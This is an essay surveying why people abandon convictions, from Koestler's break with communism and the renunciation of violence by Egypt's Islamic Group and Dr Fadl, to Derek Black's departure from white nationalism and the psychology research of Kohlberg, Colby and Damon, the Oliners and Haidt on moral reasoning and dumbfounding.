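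Koestler told this story in *The God That Failed* (1949), in which six writers explained why they had believed in communism and why they stopped. According to the Helen Suzman Foundation's essay of the same name, Koestler, Ignazio Silone and Richard Wright had been party members for some time, while André Gide, Louis Fischer and Stephen Spender had mostly admired the party from outside. The book grew out of arguments between Koestler and its editor, the British politician Richard Crossman. A reader's notes, *The God That Failed, ed. Richard Crossman* (2023), quote Crossman asking Koestler to describe joining the party, "not what you feel about it now, but what you felt then". This was hard because Koestler was writing more than ten years after he left, and people who have changed their minds may remember their old reasons as worse than they were.

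### How Koestler and Fischer stopped believing

Koestler came to think of communist doctrine as a closed system. By his later definition, believers in such a system claim that it explains everything, and they reinterpret damaging evidence until it fits. They also answer critics by attributing the criticism to motives deduced from the system's own principles. If a party member complained about the famine, his comrades could blame his middle-class upbringing, and this was hard to answer because he often had grown up in a middle-class family.

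Another passage in the book, probably by Fischer, an American journalist who had spent years in Moscow, compares the writer's pro-Soviet attitude to religious conviction, which he thought neither came from logical argument nor yielded to it. Bernard Avishai similarly questions whether Marxist economics ever really persuaded Koestler, noting that he could not find terms like "surplus value" anywhere in Koestler's memoirs and novels. He sees Koestler as a lonely young man drawn to rigid ideas and to the fellowship of a pack. Koestler did accept Marx's view of history as a conflict between classes, so theory played some part. But economic arguments were unlikely to make him leave the party if they had not led him to join it.

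Prison had more effect on Koestler. Franco's troops captured him in Spain in February 1937, and he spent about three months in a cell expecting to be shot. He came out believing that people are not units in a political calculation and that the end justifies the means only within narrow limits. He admitted that these beliefs were commonplace, but each was incompatible with his communism.

The following year he agreed to speak about Spain to a group of exiled German writers in Paris. Taylor (2023) describes how a party representative asked to see his text and wanted him to denounce the POUM, a Spanish Marxist party that the communists accused of working for Franco. Koestler refused both requests and added three sentences to the end of his speech. He said that no movement, party or person can claim to be infallible, and that persecuting a friend who takes a different road to the same end is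 as foolish as appeasing an enemy. He ended with Thomas Mann's view that a harmful truth is better in the long run than a useful lie. Koestler resigned from the party soon after.

With these sentences, Koestler disputed the party's right to decide which objections count, but nothing Marx wrote about history or economics. Without that right, the party could no longer protect the system from objections. Even so, he continued to believe that the Soviet Union was the world's last hope until August 1939, when Stalin made his pact with Hitler.

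Fischer also broke with communism over the pact. He called the event that finally makes a person leave their "Kronstadt", after the naval base where the Bolsheviks crushed a sailors' revolt in 1921, and he observed that people can doubt for years before they reach theirs. Lukács, though, was living in Moscow at the time of the pact and remained a communist. Those who did leave often kept some of their communist beliefs. The American critic Norman Podhoretz complained that the anti-communism of *The God That Failed* had too many reservations to last.

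### Disengagement and deradicalization

Koestler left the party more than a year before he gave up on the Soviet Union. Terrorism researchers have names for these two changes. In a talk summarized by the Wilson Center, the psychologist John Horgan used "disengagement" for a change in behaviour, usually ceasing to take part in terrorism, and "deradicalization" for a change in belief. Someone who stops planting bombs but still thinks the bombings were justified has disengaged without deradicalizing.

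*A World Without Jihad?* (Ashour, 2008) studied whole movements and used "deradicalization" more broadly. In Algeria, the Islamic Salvation Army declared a ceasefire in 1997 and disarmed, but it never published a religious case against violence. Ashour calls this pragmatic deradicalization, while Horgan would call it disengagement. Ashour calls deradicalization "comprehensive" only when a movement stops the violence, rejects the doctrine behind it and dissolves its armed units without splitting. One example is al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya (the Islamic Group), which was the largest armed Islamist movement in Egypt.

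### The Egyptian ceasefire and the books

The Islamic Group helped assassinate President Anwar Sadat in 1981 and fought an insurgency against his successor, Hosni Mubarak, in the 1990s. Official records for 1992 to 1996 list 471 dead among its members, 401 among the security forces, 306 Egyptian civilians and 97 tourists. On 5 July 1997, at a military trial of the group's members, Muhammad al-Amin Abdul 'Alim read out a statement by six of the group's imprisoned founders, who called off all operations in Egypt and abroad.

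The founders had not consulted the leaders in exile, and several of them condemned the ceasefire. In November gunmen killed 58 tourists at Luxor. According to Ashour, the gunmen had been hiding in a remote area, had not heard about the ceasefire and were carrying out an order from 1996. He calls the attack the last violent act by the group's members. In March 1999 the leaders in Egypt and abroad jointly endorsed the ceasefire. The first four books revising the group's doctrine came out in January 2002, and by 2007 there were about 25.

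Nagih Ibrahim, the group's main ideologue, had argued in 1990 that the soldiers of good and the soldiers of evil would inevitably clash. In 2002 he told prisoners that jihad is only a means, and that if it cannot reach its ends, people should choose another means. The founders then compared their aims with the results. They had wanted the freedom to preach, but the government had banned their preaching altogether. They had also wanted to free their prisoners, but Karam Zuhdi, the head of the group's council, said the fighting had raised the number of prisoners from 2,000 to 20,000. The founders concluded that jihad had harmed Islam and that Islam therefore forbade it in this case.

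This argument changes less than it may seem to, because it would allow violence again if violence began to work. The group also still rejected democracy. Some of the books went further. Two criticized al-Qaeda, and in a new edition of his 1990 book, Ibrahim criticized the original and argued that religious rulings are uncertain and change over time. Dawn reported that the leaders also gave up the idea that taking state power was the key to making Egypt more devout.

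The group changed its conduct first and published a new doctrine more than four years later, the order the rationalization view predicts. When the founders declared the ceasefire, analysts told the Los Angeles Times (1997) that the founders felt they were losing and wanted time to regroup. The founders credited religious study for their rethinking, but The Nation's *Egypt's Islamist Dilemma* attributes it at least partly to pressure from the regime. Other Egyptian groups doubted the founders' sincerity, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008).

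The length of time that has passed makes it less likely that the men were only regrouping. Lawrence Wright (2008), in *The Rebellion Within*, his testimony to the United States Congress, said that very few of the men Egypt released went back to violence. But even if the founders were sincere, prison may have led them to their new views, because people can honestly accept an argument that they would never have looked for if they had been winning. In Wright (2008), *The Heretic*, Zuhdi gives both age and reflection as reasons. "We started growing older," he says, and he adds that they began to examine the evidence, read books and reconsider.

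### Prison and the leaders' authority

Harsh prison conditions gave some militant leaders reasons to reject the ceasefire, rather than simply wearing them down. When Mamduh Yusuf, a former head of the group's military wing, heard about the ceasefire, he had kidney failure and could not get treatment. His mother had just died after more than five years of being unable to visit him. He told Ashour that if he had accepted the ceasefire in those conditions, his followers would have seen it as weakness or even betrayal. Usama Hafiz, one of the founders, had opposed violence for years, but he rejected the plan at first because of how guards treated prisoners where he was held.

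Yusuf later drew a different conclusion from the same suffering. He reasoned that if God had been on their side, the members and their families would not have gone through all this, so there must have been something theologically wrong with the decision to fight. This argument from repression is weak, since by the same reasoning a victory would have proved that the killing was right, but it made sense to a man who expected God to take sides.

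Prison also brought the Islamists together with people they would otherwise have avoided. Saad Eddin Ibrahim, a jailed democracy activist, recalled that the group's leaders asked him why the world protested his detention but ignored that of thousands of Islamists. That question led to discussions of democracy and human rights, and Ashour sees traces of those discussions in the later books.

Ordinary members had heard the case against violence long before their leaders made it. Between 1988 and 1994, scholars from al-Azhar, the great centre of Sunni learning in Cairo, tried several times to convince the group that Islam forbids violence against the state and society. Members dismissed many of them as agents of the regime and threatened independent preachers who made similar arguments. Yusuf said that he and his comrades finally accepted the arguments when they came from the founders "because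 we know their history". At a meeting in 2002, members became so critical that Essam Dirbala, one of the founders, asked whether they should cancel the initiative. After a silence, a man from Assyut called him "our master" and told him to carry on, because they were listening.

Few historical cases come this close to testing the same argument with two different speakers, but the circumstances had also changed. By 2002 the insurgency had failed, prison conditions were improving and the government was beginning to release people. It was also reasonable for the members to care who was speaking, because the founders, like Clarkson's witnesses, were testifying against themselves. However, the founders also stood to gain their freedom.

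Authority seems to have been enough to stop the fighting but not to change what everyone believed. Yusuf was "not convinced at all" in 1997 but obeyed because it was an order. Another member told Ashour that they had taken up arms on God's orders and should not lay them down on human orders, even the founders', unless the founders proved their case from religion. The founders spent ten months of 2002 touring the prisons to make that religious case.

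Ashour concludes that movements deradicalize when repression and contact with outsiders lead respected leaders to reconsider, and those leaders then persuade their followers while the state offers rewards. In Egypt the rewards included family visits, better food and release from prison. This explanation fits his cases well, but he studied only a few movements and the four causes tend to appear together, so he cannot say how much argument contributed.

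### Dr Fadl and Zawahiri

Al-Jihad, the second-largest armed group in Egypt, was a secret organization whose factions often did not know one another. Several of their commanders called for an end to violence after 1997, and the others ignored them. That changed in 2007 with Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, a physician known as Dr Fadl. He had led al-Jihad from 1987 to 1993, when Ayman al-Zawahiri, later Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, took over.

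Fadl had written much of the doctrine he was about to attack. According to Wright's testimony to Congress, Fadl taught in his 1988 guide for recruits that jihad is the natural state of Islam and that Muslims must overthrow unbelieving rulers, which in his view meant practically all of them. Six years later he published a longer book on *takfir*, the practice of declaring that a professed Muslim is not really one. He applied it to anyone who worked for those governments or supported democracy, and al-Qaeda's leaders could use it to justify killing almost anyone who opposed them.

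Yemen jailed Fadl soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later handed him over to Egypt. In prison there he wrote his 2007 tract, *Rationalizing Jihad in Egypt and the World*, which set conditions for jihad that few attacks could meet. Under these conditions, a fighter needs permission from his parents and creditors and the blessing of a qualified scholar. He has no duty to fight an enemy twice as strong. He may not kill civilians, including Christians and Jews, unless they are attacking Muslims, and he must leave *takfir* to the jurists. Fadl did not renounce jihad, and he still supported the Taliban's war in Afghanistan.

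Fadl thought the attacks of 11 September broke these rules because the hijackers killed people for their nationality. He also thought the hijackers had betrayed their hosts, because they had entered the United States on visas, and he regarded a visa as a contract of safe passage. Speaking to the newspaper *al-Hayat*, he asked what good it does to destroy one of your enemy's buildings if he then destroys one of your countries.

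Zawahiri began replying before the tract appeared. When Fadl announced it by fax, Zawahiri asked whether the fax machines in Egyptian cells ran on the same line as the electric-shock machines. In March 2008 he published a letter of about two hundred pages, which Ashour (2009), in *Ending Jihadism?*, calls *The Vindication*. He argued that most scholars allow attacks on unbelievers even when there are Muslims among them. On the visas, he argued that the United States seized Muslims without respecting theirs, so al-Qaeda had no reason to respect visas either. He also denied that the attacks had harmed Muslims, arguing that the wars that followed were wearing America down.

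Wright thinks Zawahiri avoided Fadl's best arguments, and Zawahiri's answer about the visas supports this. Fadl argued that the hijackers had accepted a promise of safety and owed something in return. America's treatment of other Muslims does not obviously cancel that obligation. The two men also disagreed about whether the attacks had helped, which was a factual question, and both could cite the same wars as evidence.

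The joke about the fax machine discredits the critic instead of answering him, much as Koestler's comrades used to do, but it raised a fair question. Wright could not say whether torture or hatred of Zawahiri had changed Fadl's mind. Zawahiri had altered one of Fadl's books without permission. Wright also suspected that the Egyptian security services were involved in writing the tract, because he thought it resembled what they and the scholars of al-Azhar would have written to refute al-Qaeda. The arguments may be good whoever wrote them, but the tract is poor evidence of how reflection affected Fadl.

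It is slightly better evidence of how his reputation affected other people. By early 2008 most of al-Jihad's factions had joined the process, but Zawahiri's faction and two small groups of prisoners refused. Egypt's Grand Mufti, Ali Gomaa, told Wright that it is very difficult to move such people even two or three degrees. He had seen men go from terrorism to extremism, or from extremism to rigidity, but had never met one who went all the way to a normal life.

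### Eighty-seven autobiographies

The Egyptian leaders changed their minds in prison and brought whole organizations with them. *Why they leave* (Altier, Boyle, Shortland and colleagues, 2017) focuses more on people who chose to leave on their own. It analyses 87 English-language autobiographies, published between 1912 and 2011, by people involved in terrorism, from bomb makers to lookouts. Their groups included right-wing, left-wing, nationalist and religious ones. Many of the writers had joined more than once, so the researchers counted periods of involvement instead of people, and found 185 periods and 170 exits.

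Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations* explains that the researchers recorded whether each exit was voluntary and whether the person left alone or with the whole group. They also recorded which reasons from a list the writer had experienced before leaving or said had played a part. Some were "push" factors, meaning bad experiences inside the group, and others were "pull" factors, such as a job, a marriage or an amnesty. The researchers then compared people who had chosen to leave on their own with people who had been forced out.

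Loss of faith in the ideology played a part in 29 per cent of decisions to leave. Disillusionment was more common, whether with the group's strategy and actions, its leaders, its other members or daily life inside it. Push factors mattered more than pull factors overall, though writers who were less committed when they left were more likely to mention a pull. Fear of becoming a victim of violence was among the least cited reasons. The study excluded people who had no choice about leaving and groups that gave up together, which may explain why this finding seems to contradict the Egyptian case.

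The 29 per cent probably understates the amount of moral reasoning. Someone who decides that his group's bombings are cruel has thought about ethics, but if he still wants the state the group is fighting for, he counts as disillusioned with its actions, not as having lost his faith. Koestler was in much the same position when he resigned. But memoirs also exaggerate moral reasoning, because a former terrorist has good reasons to present himself as a thoughtful person who saw through a bad idea, and those who write books are probably more reflective than those who leave quietly.

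Interviews also suggest that leaving is a slow process. In a study of British and Indonesian extremists, Kenney and Chernov Hwang (2021) found that no single factor explains why people withdraw. Members usually leave because disagreements build up over time, and their studies, jobs and friends outside the movement help draw them away.

### Derek Black's friends

Adrianne Black, who grew up as Derek Black, was the expected heir to the American white nationalist movement. According to Abrams Books' description of her memoir, *The Klansman's Son* (2024), her father, Don Black, was a former Grand Wizard of the Ku Klux Klan and started Stormfront, the first white supremacist website. Her parents homeschooled her. She later said in an interview, WNYC's *How A Rising Star Of White Nationalism Broke Free From The Movement*, that her family believed race was the defining feature of humanity and that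 people could be happy only in a society of one race.

She began to question this at New College of Florida. Like many white supremacists, she had romanticized medieval Europe as a triumph of the white race. According to Chapter 16's *Leaving White Supremacy*, serious study of the period showed her the errors in that view. Most students who knew who she was shunned her, and some protested her presence. A few invited her on sailing trips and to Shabbat dinners, the Friday evening meals that begin the Jewish sabbath. She went to the dinners week after week, and some of the Jewish students became her friends.

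In an essay on the memoir, Carl Yonker credits community, dialogue, education and empathy, while Chapter 16 gives most weight to Black's relationship with a classmate named Allison, who was repelled by Black's past. The friendships and the evidence may be compatible explanations. Black's family had taught her that people can be happy only among their own race, but she enjoyed those dinners, so her friendships were themselves evidence against that teaching. Her friends also gave her somewhere to go, which Plato's young man did not have.

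Nobody knows how often such invitations work, since the people they fail to change don't write memoirs about them. Black left her radio show and the website and gave up the ideology, but at first she kept this private. Allison pressed her to renounce it publicly, and in 2013 the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks hate groups, published her statement.

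## Moral reasoning, moral exemplars and Haidt's challenge, 1958 to 2015

Nobody can tell from Adrianne Black's life alone how she would have turned out without the Shabbat dinners or without the medieval history. To compare moral thinking across many people, psychologists gave them all the same problems. Lawrence Kohlberg began doing this for his doctorate at the University of Chicago, which he completed in 1958. He interviewed boys aged 10, 13 and 16 about invented dilemmas, then interviewed many of them again every few years for two decades.

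### Kohlberg and the druggist

In the best-known dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price, and the druggist refuses to sell it for less or to let him pay later. Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should have done that, and why.

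Kohlberg sorted the answers into three levels, each with two stages. At the preconventional level, children think about rewards and punishments. In an example from JoVE, a child might think that Heinz should not steal because he would get into trouble or make people angry. Crain (1985) writes in *Theories of Development* that a child at stage 1 assumes that powerful authorities hand down fixed rules, which he must obey without question. By stage 2, the child has noticed that people want different things and can bargain over them.

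At the conventional level, people think about what others expect of Heinz. They may say he should steal because a good husband protects his wife (stage 3), or that he should not because society would fall apart if everyone broke the law when it suited them (stage 4). At the postconventional level, people appeal to principles they could use to judge the law itself. The textbook chapter *Moral Development* gives the example that Heinz should break in because his wife's life matters more than what might happen to him for breaking the law.

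Scorers ignore the verdict and look at the reasons, so two people can disagree about what Heinz should do and receive the same score. In the later version of the method, a scorer matches each reason in the transcript to examples in a manual and works out which stage the person uses most across several dilemmas. This requires some judgment. For example, the answer that Heinz should respect property because the rule is essential for social order also counts as postconventional in the same textbook chapter, but another scorer could easily put it at stage 4. Kohlberg had other judges score a sample of interviews independently and found that they mostly agreed, though Crain advises anyone else who uses the interview to check agreement between scorers before scoring a whole sample. James Rest later devised the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire that takes less work to use, in which people rank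 ready-made considerations by importance. Their score depends on how often they choose postconventional ones.

Kohlberg thought that people move through the stages in order and that thinking causes them to advance. Haidt (2001) attacks the theory in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, but first summarizes it. Children start as egoists, and as their minds develop they learn to see a situation from other people's positions, which makes their earlier reasons look inadequate. Kohlberg accepted that feelings play a part in moral decisions but held that "the moral force in personality is cognitive". In a lecture published in 1970 he called his view Platonic and agreed with Socrates that whoever knows the good chooses it.

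Kohlberg also found students who resembled Plato's lawless young men. In 1969 he and Richard Kramer reported that about a fifth of the students they had followed scored lower in their second or third year of college than at the end of high school. As schoolboys these students had defended the rules of their society, but now they thought that morality was arbitrary and that people might as well please themselves. All of them had recovered by 25. Kohlberg at first thought they had fallen back to stage 2. He later placed them at "stage 4½", where a person has realized that his society's rules are only one set among many but has no principles yet for choosing between them.

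Unlike the adopted son in the *Republic*, Kohlberg's students replaced what they had lost, and they did so before they were thirty. The group was small, though. Kohlberg's theory also did not allow for these cases, and he revised his scoring partly because of them, so his later finding that people hardly ever move down a stage is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Does better reasoning lead to better conduct?

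If Kohlberg and Socrates were right, people who reason at higher stages should behave better. Augusto Blasi's review of the evidence, *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), contrasted the view that moral conduct is essentially rational with one that emphasizes needs and tendencies to act. He found more than seventy studies, and about three in four reported that people who scored higher on moral reasoning behaved better in some way.

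The results varied with the kind of behaviour. Most studies comparing delinquents with other young people found that the delinquents reasoned at lower stages. People at higher stages were also better at resisting pressure to change their moral opinions. The evidence that they were more honest or generous was mixed. There was little support for the idea that postconventional reasoners are better at resisting social pressure in their actions, which was the most important result for Kohlberg's theory.

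*Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* notes that the correlations were also consistently small. Psychologists usually put them at around 0.3. If half of a large group cheat on a test and half of the group reason at a high stage, a correlation of 0.3 would mean that the high-stage reasoners are considerably less likely to cheat than the others (35 per cent compared with 65 per cent), but that many of them still do.

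Good conduct and advanced moral reasoning don't always go together, even when researchers have an official record of the conduct. In December 1964 police arrested hundreds of students at a sit-in for free speech at the University of California, Berkeley. Norma Haan, Brewster Smith and Jeanne Block (1968) found that postconventional reasoners were unusually common among those arrested, as Kohlberg would have predicted. But men at stage 2, who were concerned mainly with their own interests, were also unusually common, so joining the sit-in didn't show that a student had thought about the rights of others.

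The link with delinquency has held up best. In 2006 Geert Jan Stams and colleagues combined 50 studies and found that juvenile delinquents scored about three-quarters of a standard deviation lower in moral reasoning than others their age, which is a large gap. The gap was even larger for those in custody and those of low intelligence. Some of it may therefore come from selection, since the police may catch less intelligent delinquents more often, and from life in custody, which gives people reason to think a lot about punishment. The studies mostly measured reasoning after the offence, so the young people may also have adopted their reasons to fit what they had done.

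Studies of teaching are a better test of causes, because teachers try to change the reasoning first. André Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma (1985) combined 55 studies of attempts to raise scores on the Defining Issues Test. Programmes in which students discussed dilemmas raised scores by about 0.41 of a standard deviation. Ordinary humanities and social studies courses, and programmes lasting less than about three weeks, each raised them by only 0.09.

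These figures give a rough idea of how much teaching could improve conduct. Assume generously that the correlation of 0.3 is entirely due to reasoning causing conduct. A programme of dilemma discussion would then improve conduct by

0.41 × 0.3 ≈ 0.12 standard deviations,

which would raise the share of students who do some good deed from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent. An ordinary course would raise it to about 51 per cent. Even if Kohlberg was right about the causes, a survey of four hundred professors would probably miss effects of this size, and few of the teaching studies measured conduct at all. Later experiments with ethics classes went straight to what students bought.

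### Twenty-three moral exemplars

Anne Colby had worked with Kohlberg on his scoring manual. For *Some Do Care* (1992), she and William Damon started from people's conduct and then looked at their reasoning. They asked about twenty philosophers, theologians, historians and others to help define a moral exemplar and then nominate some. The criteria included a lasting commitment to moral ideals, a willingness to risk one's interests for them and a realistic humility about one's importance. Colby and Damon interviewed 23 of the nominees, all Americans.

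*Some Do Care* concentrates on five of its moral exemplars, according to Spirituality & Practice. Suzie Valadez had spent years providing food, clothing and medical care to thousands of poor Mexicans, and people in El Paso called her the "Queen of the Dumps". Jack Coleman had been president of a college and of a foundation.

The exemplars scored from stage 3 to stage 5 when Colby and Damon gave them Kohlberg's dilemmas, and only about half reasoned at the postconventional level. Evidently, people can devote their lives to strangers while explaining their moral views mainly in terms of what a good person would do.

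Unlike Clarkson, most of the exemplars had not reasoned their way to a commitment and then acted on it. Virginia Durr grew up in a segregationist family in Alabama. At Wellesley College in the early 1920s, she objected to eating at the same table as a Black student, and the head of her house told her she could comply or leave. She stayed, mostly because she liked Wellesley. In Washington in the 1930s she joined a campaign against the poll tax, which kept many white southern women from voting. Through the campaign she met Black activists, and she gradually took up their cause as well. In December 1955 she went with her husband and the activist E. D. Nixon to bail Rosa Parks out of jail.

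Colby and Damon thought many of the commitments grew this way. A person joins others to pursue a shared goal, and they introduce her to goals she would not have chosen at the start. Durr's values changed a great deal, but in small steps, usually taken with other people. Black's dinners worked similarly. The exemplars also reported little inner conflict, and many of them, unlike Clarkson, said they had never felt they had a choice.

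Walker (2006) points out that Colby and Damon had no comparison group and no objective method. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether exemplars are unusual in their certainty or in how they acquired their goals. Later studies included comparison groups but got conflicting results on moral reasoning. Daniel Hart and Suzanne Fegley (1995) matched 15 unusually caring teenagers in Camden, New Jersey, with others from the same neighbourhoods and found no difference in moral reasoning. Kyle Matsuba and Lawrence Walker (2004) studied young adults whom social organizations had nominated for their commitment and found that they reasoned at a somewhat higher level than their matched peers.

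Damon and Colby (2013), in *Why a true account of human development requires exemplar research*, defend studying exemplars. They argue that studies of the general population make morality look irrational, self-interested and subject to outside control, and that psychologists will not understand the best conduct if they never study it. This is reasonable, and a study without a comparison group can still disprove some claims. For example, a few exemplars at stage 3 are enough to show that extraordinary conduct does not require postconventional reasoning, though they can't show that reasoning made no difference to the other exemplars.

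### The Oliners and the rescuers

Samuel Oliner was a boy in Poland when the Nazis killed his family, and he survived because a Christian woman helped him pass as a Catholic. In *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), he and his wife, Pearl Oliner, compared people who had rescued Jews in Nazi Europe with people who had not. They interviewed 406 rescuers whose stories Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority, had verified. They also interviewed 126 non-rescuers of similar background and 150 Jewish survivors. More than fifty of the non-rescuers said they had helped Jews or the resistance in some way, so the two groups were not completely distinct.

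The rescuers remembered being taught little moral theory. They more often described parents who cared about other people and applied the same moral standards to everyone. About four in ten rescuers said their parents had taught them this, compared with little more than one in ten non-rescuers. Their parents had also hit them less and explained things more than non-rescuers' parents had. A child whose father tells her why she should not have hurt somebody gets reasons as well as an example, so imitation alone is too simple an explanation of how the rescuers' upbringing influenced them.

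The Oliners sorted the rescuers by what had first moved them to help. Just over half had responded to the expectations of a group they belonged to, such as a church or a resistance network. Another 37 per cent had responded to the suffering of the person in front of them. Only 11 per cent had acted mainly on principles of their own, such as justice. More than 70 per cent said they had decided within minutes, and most had consulted nobody.

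A rescuer with a family at her door had to decide quickly, but she may have settled years earlier how she ought to treat such people. Alternatively, people who stopped to reflect may have tended to find reasons to refuse. The Oliners did not measure how much anyone had thought about ethics before the war, so their data can't separate these explanations.

Opportunity also mattered. About two-thirds of the rescuers first helped because somebody asked them to. Federico Varese and Meir Yaish (2000) reanalysed the interviews and found that nearly everyone in the sample who was asked had agreed. The Oliners had deliberately included far more rescuers than a random sample would contain, so this does not mean that nearly everyone in occupied Europe would have agreed. But some of the non-rescuers may have differed from the rescuers mainly in not having been asked.

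The interviews took place about forty years after the events. By then the rescuers had told their stories many times, and Israel had honoured them. A woman who has been honoured as a heroine may well remember her mother as kinder than she really was. The non-rescuers had the opposite problem, since they had to explain why they did nothing, and a cold or frightened upbringing would help explain it. The interviews also left out rescuers who had been caught and killed. The people they had saved could confirm what a rescuer had done for them, but they usually knew nothing about her childhood.

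### Haidt's lawyer

The rescuers and exemplars said that they had simply known what to do. In his 2001 paper, Jonathan Haidt, then at the University of Virginia, proposed that people make most of their moral judgments this way, by intuition, a quick evaluation that appears in the mind without conscious steps. Conscious reasoning usually comes afterwards, when somebody asks for a justification. Haidt compared the person giving the justification to a lawyer building a case, whereas Kohlberg had imagined a judge looking for the truth.

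Haidt gave four reasons for doubting that reasoning causes moral judgments. First, psychologists had concentrated on reasoning and neglected intuition. Second, people often reason towards conclusions they want to reach. Third, they make up justifications after the fact and sincerely believe they have been objective. Fourth, moral action correlates more strongly with moral emotion than with moral reasoning. Only the fourth is about conduct, and Blasi's small correlations fit it well.

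Haidt also objected to how his opponents interpreted their data. Elliot Turiel and colleagues (1991) had found that people who thought abortion was wrong generally believed that life begins at conception, and had interpreted this belief as the basis of the judgment. Haidt replied that a gut feeling against abortion could just as easily produce the belief. Because a correlation between reasons and judgments is compatible with either causing the other, only an experiment that changes people's reasons can show whether their judgments change as a result.

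Haidt accepted that argument can change people's minds. He called his theory the social intuitionist model because he thought people's judgments change mostly through the influence of others. A friend's reasons may prompt a new intuition, and people also adopt the judgments of those around them without hearing any reasons. He thought people could also change their judgments by thinking alone, but rarely did. They might look at a case from another side and have a different intuition about it, or follow an argument to a conclusion that their intuition rejects.

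Haidt thought that this last ability might be common only among philosophers, who are trained to accept disturbing conclusions. Later experiments cast some doubt on whether philosophers are an exception, since even their judgments depend on the order in which they read the cases. But Haidt allowed that a few people with this ability could influence a whole society by arguing for their conclusions. Clarkson, who read Benezet alone and then persuaded others, fits the model fairly well.

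Haidt's model described how people judge, and he did not recommend that they judge this way. He cited evidence that intuitions can lead to terrible decisions about public policy and health. He also presented the model as a plausible alternative to Kohlberg's rather than an established fact, because much of his evidence came from research on topics other than morality.

### Julie and Mark

Haidt's most famous evidence came from a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, travelling in France on their summer vacation. They decide to have sex, using two kinds of contraception. They enjoy it, resolve not to do it again and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. Haidt and his colleagues wrote the story so that nobody in it is harmed, then asked students whether what Julie and Mark did was all right.

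*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) is a 29-page report from the psychology department at Lund University in Sweden and never appeared in a journal. An interviewer questioned 31 students at the University of Virginia and argued against whatever they said. If a student mentioned birth defects, he pointed out that the siblings had used contraception, and if a student said the siblings would suffer emotionally, he pointed out that they hadn't. Many eventually said that they could not explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, which they defined as keeping a moral judgment stubbornly and with some puzzlement, without reasons to support it.

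The share of the 31 students who approved of what the siblings did rose from 20 per cent to 32 per cent by the end, an increase of about four people. The interviewer therefore changed a few minds, even on a subject chosen because people feel strongly about it.

The researchers also gave the students the Heinz dilemma, and the students were more willing to discuss reasons for that one. In another task, they offered each student two dollars to sign a paper selling his or her soul. The paper stated that it was not a legal contract, yet most of the students refused, including many who could not justify refusing. Refusing to sign is a small piece of conduct, so the result shows that an unexplained feeling can be enough to stop someone from acting, though not what happens when the person has had time to think about the feeling.

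Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, thought that the students had good reasons and that the interviewer had talked them out of mentioning those reasons. They ran three new studies with American undergraduates. In the first, 24 students rated how far they believed parts of the story on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 for the claim that the relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that nothing bad would come of it for anyone.

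The second study repeated the interview with 28 students, 21 of whom disapproved. The interviewer told them it was "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the students who heard this changed their verdict, but most withdrew their reasons, and the average number of reasons they chose from a printed list fell from about two to less than one. Fifteen students seemed dumbfounded, saying at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. Yet when the researchers asked what they themselves believed, all 21 still expected bad consequences. Most later said they had felt pressure to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm was done.

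For the third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students several times over a semester, so that a student's answer to one question would be less likely to influence the next. They wanted to find people who had no reason to object. Such a person would have to believe both that the siblings did no harm and that breaking a moral rule for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students held both beliefs, and only four of them had said the siblings did wrong.

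When the researchers interviewed these four, one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. Two women noticed that their answers were inconsistent. One resolved this by deciding that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong after all, and the other by giving up the principle that harmless acts are always acceptable. The fourth student admitted the inconsistency but would not or could not resolve it. Royzman and colleagues concluded that one of the 53 students was truly dumbfounded.

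That percentage is a little unfair to Haidt. Most of the 53 could not have been dumbfounded, because they either approved of what the siblings did or had a reason to disapprove. Only three students sincerely condemned the act without having a reason, and one of them did what Haidt would have predicted. Three people are too few to support a conclusion, though the study does show that such people are hard to find.

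Haidt could also reply that the students only expected harm because they already felt that incest was wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may happen, but argue that someone who sincerely expects harm still has a reason. They are right that such a person isn't dumbfounded, but if the feeling produced the belief, the person is still reasoning to justify an intuition, as Haidt claims. Their results on disgust count against him more directly. In the third study, students who felt more disgust were more likely to condemn the siblings, but disgust no longer predicted condemnation after the researchers controlled for whether a student believed the relationship would survive.

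Other experiments suggest that dumbfounding depends partly on the conditions of the interview. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people could more easily justify a judgment about the character of someone who did something harmless but offensive than a judgment about the act itself. Haidt and Björklund reported in 2008, as quoted in lecture notes entitled *Moral Dumbfounding*, that distracting people during the interview made them more dumbfounded but didn't change their judgments or make them easier to persuade. Finding words for a judgment evidently takes effort that making the judgment does not. This supports Haidt's claim that people don't work out their verdicts when asked for them. They could still have worked them out years earlier.

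### Two minutes to think

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tried to show that reasons could change these judgments. In an experiment published in 2012, they gave people a story about consensual sex between adult siblings, followed by either a strong or a weak argument defending the siblings. The strong argument was that humans evolved to feel disgust at incest because it produces unhealthy children, so the feeling is no reason to condemn siblings who use contraception. The weak one was that the siblings' lovemaking would add to the amount of love in the world. Some people in each group had to answer immediately, and the others had to wait two minutes first.

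Sykora's *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani* reports that the 142 participants came from a study pool at Harvard, and that the strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one only among those who had extra time. If people reasoned like lawyers defending a judgment they had already made, as Haidt proposed, extra time should have helped them find objections to both arguments. They seem instead to have used it to tell a good argument from a bad one.

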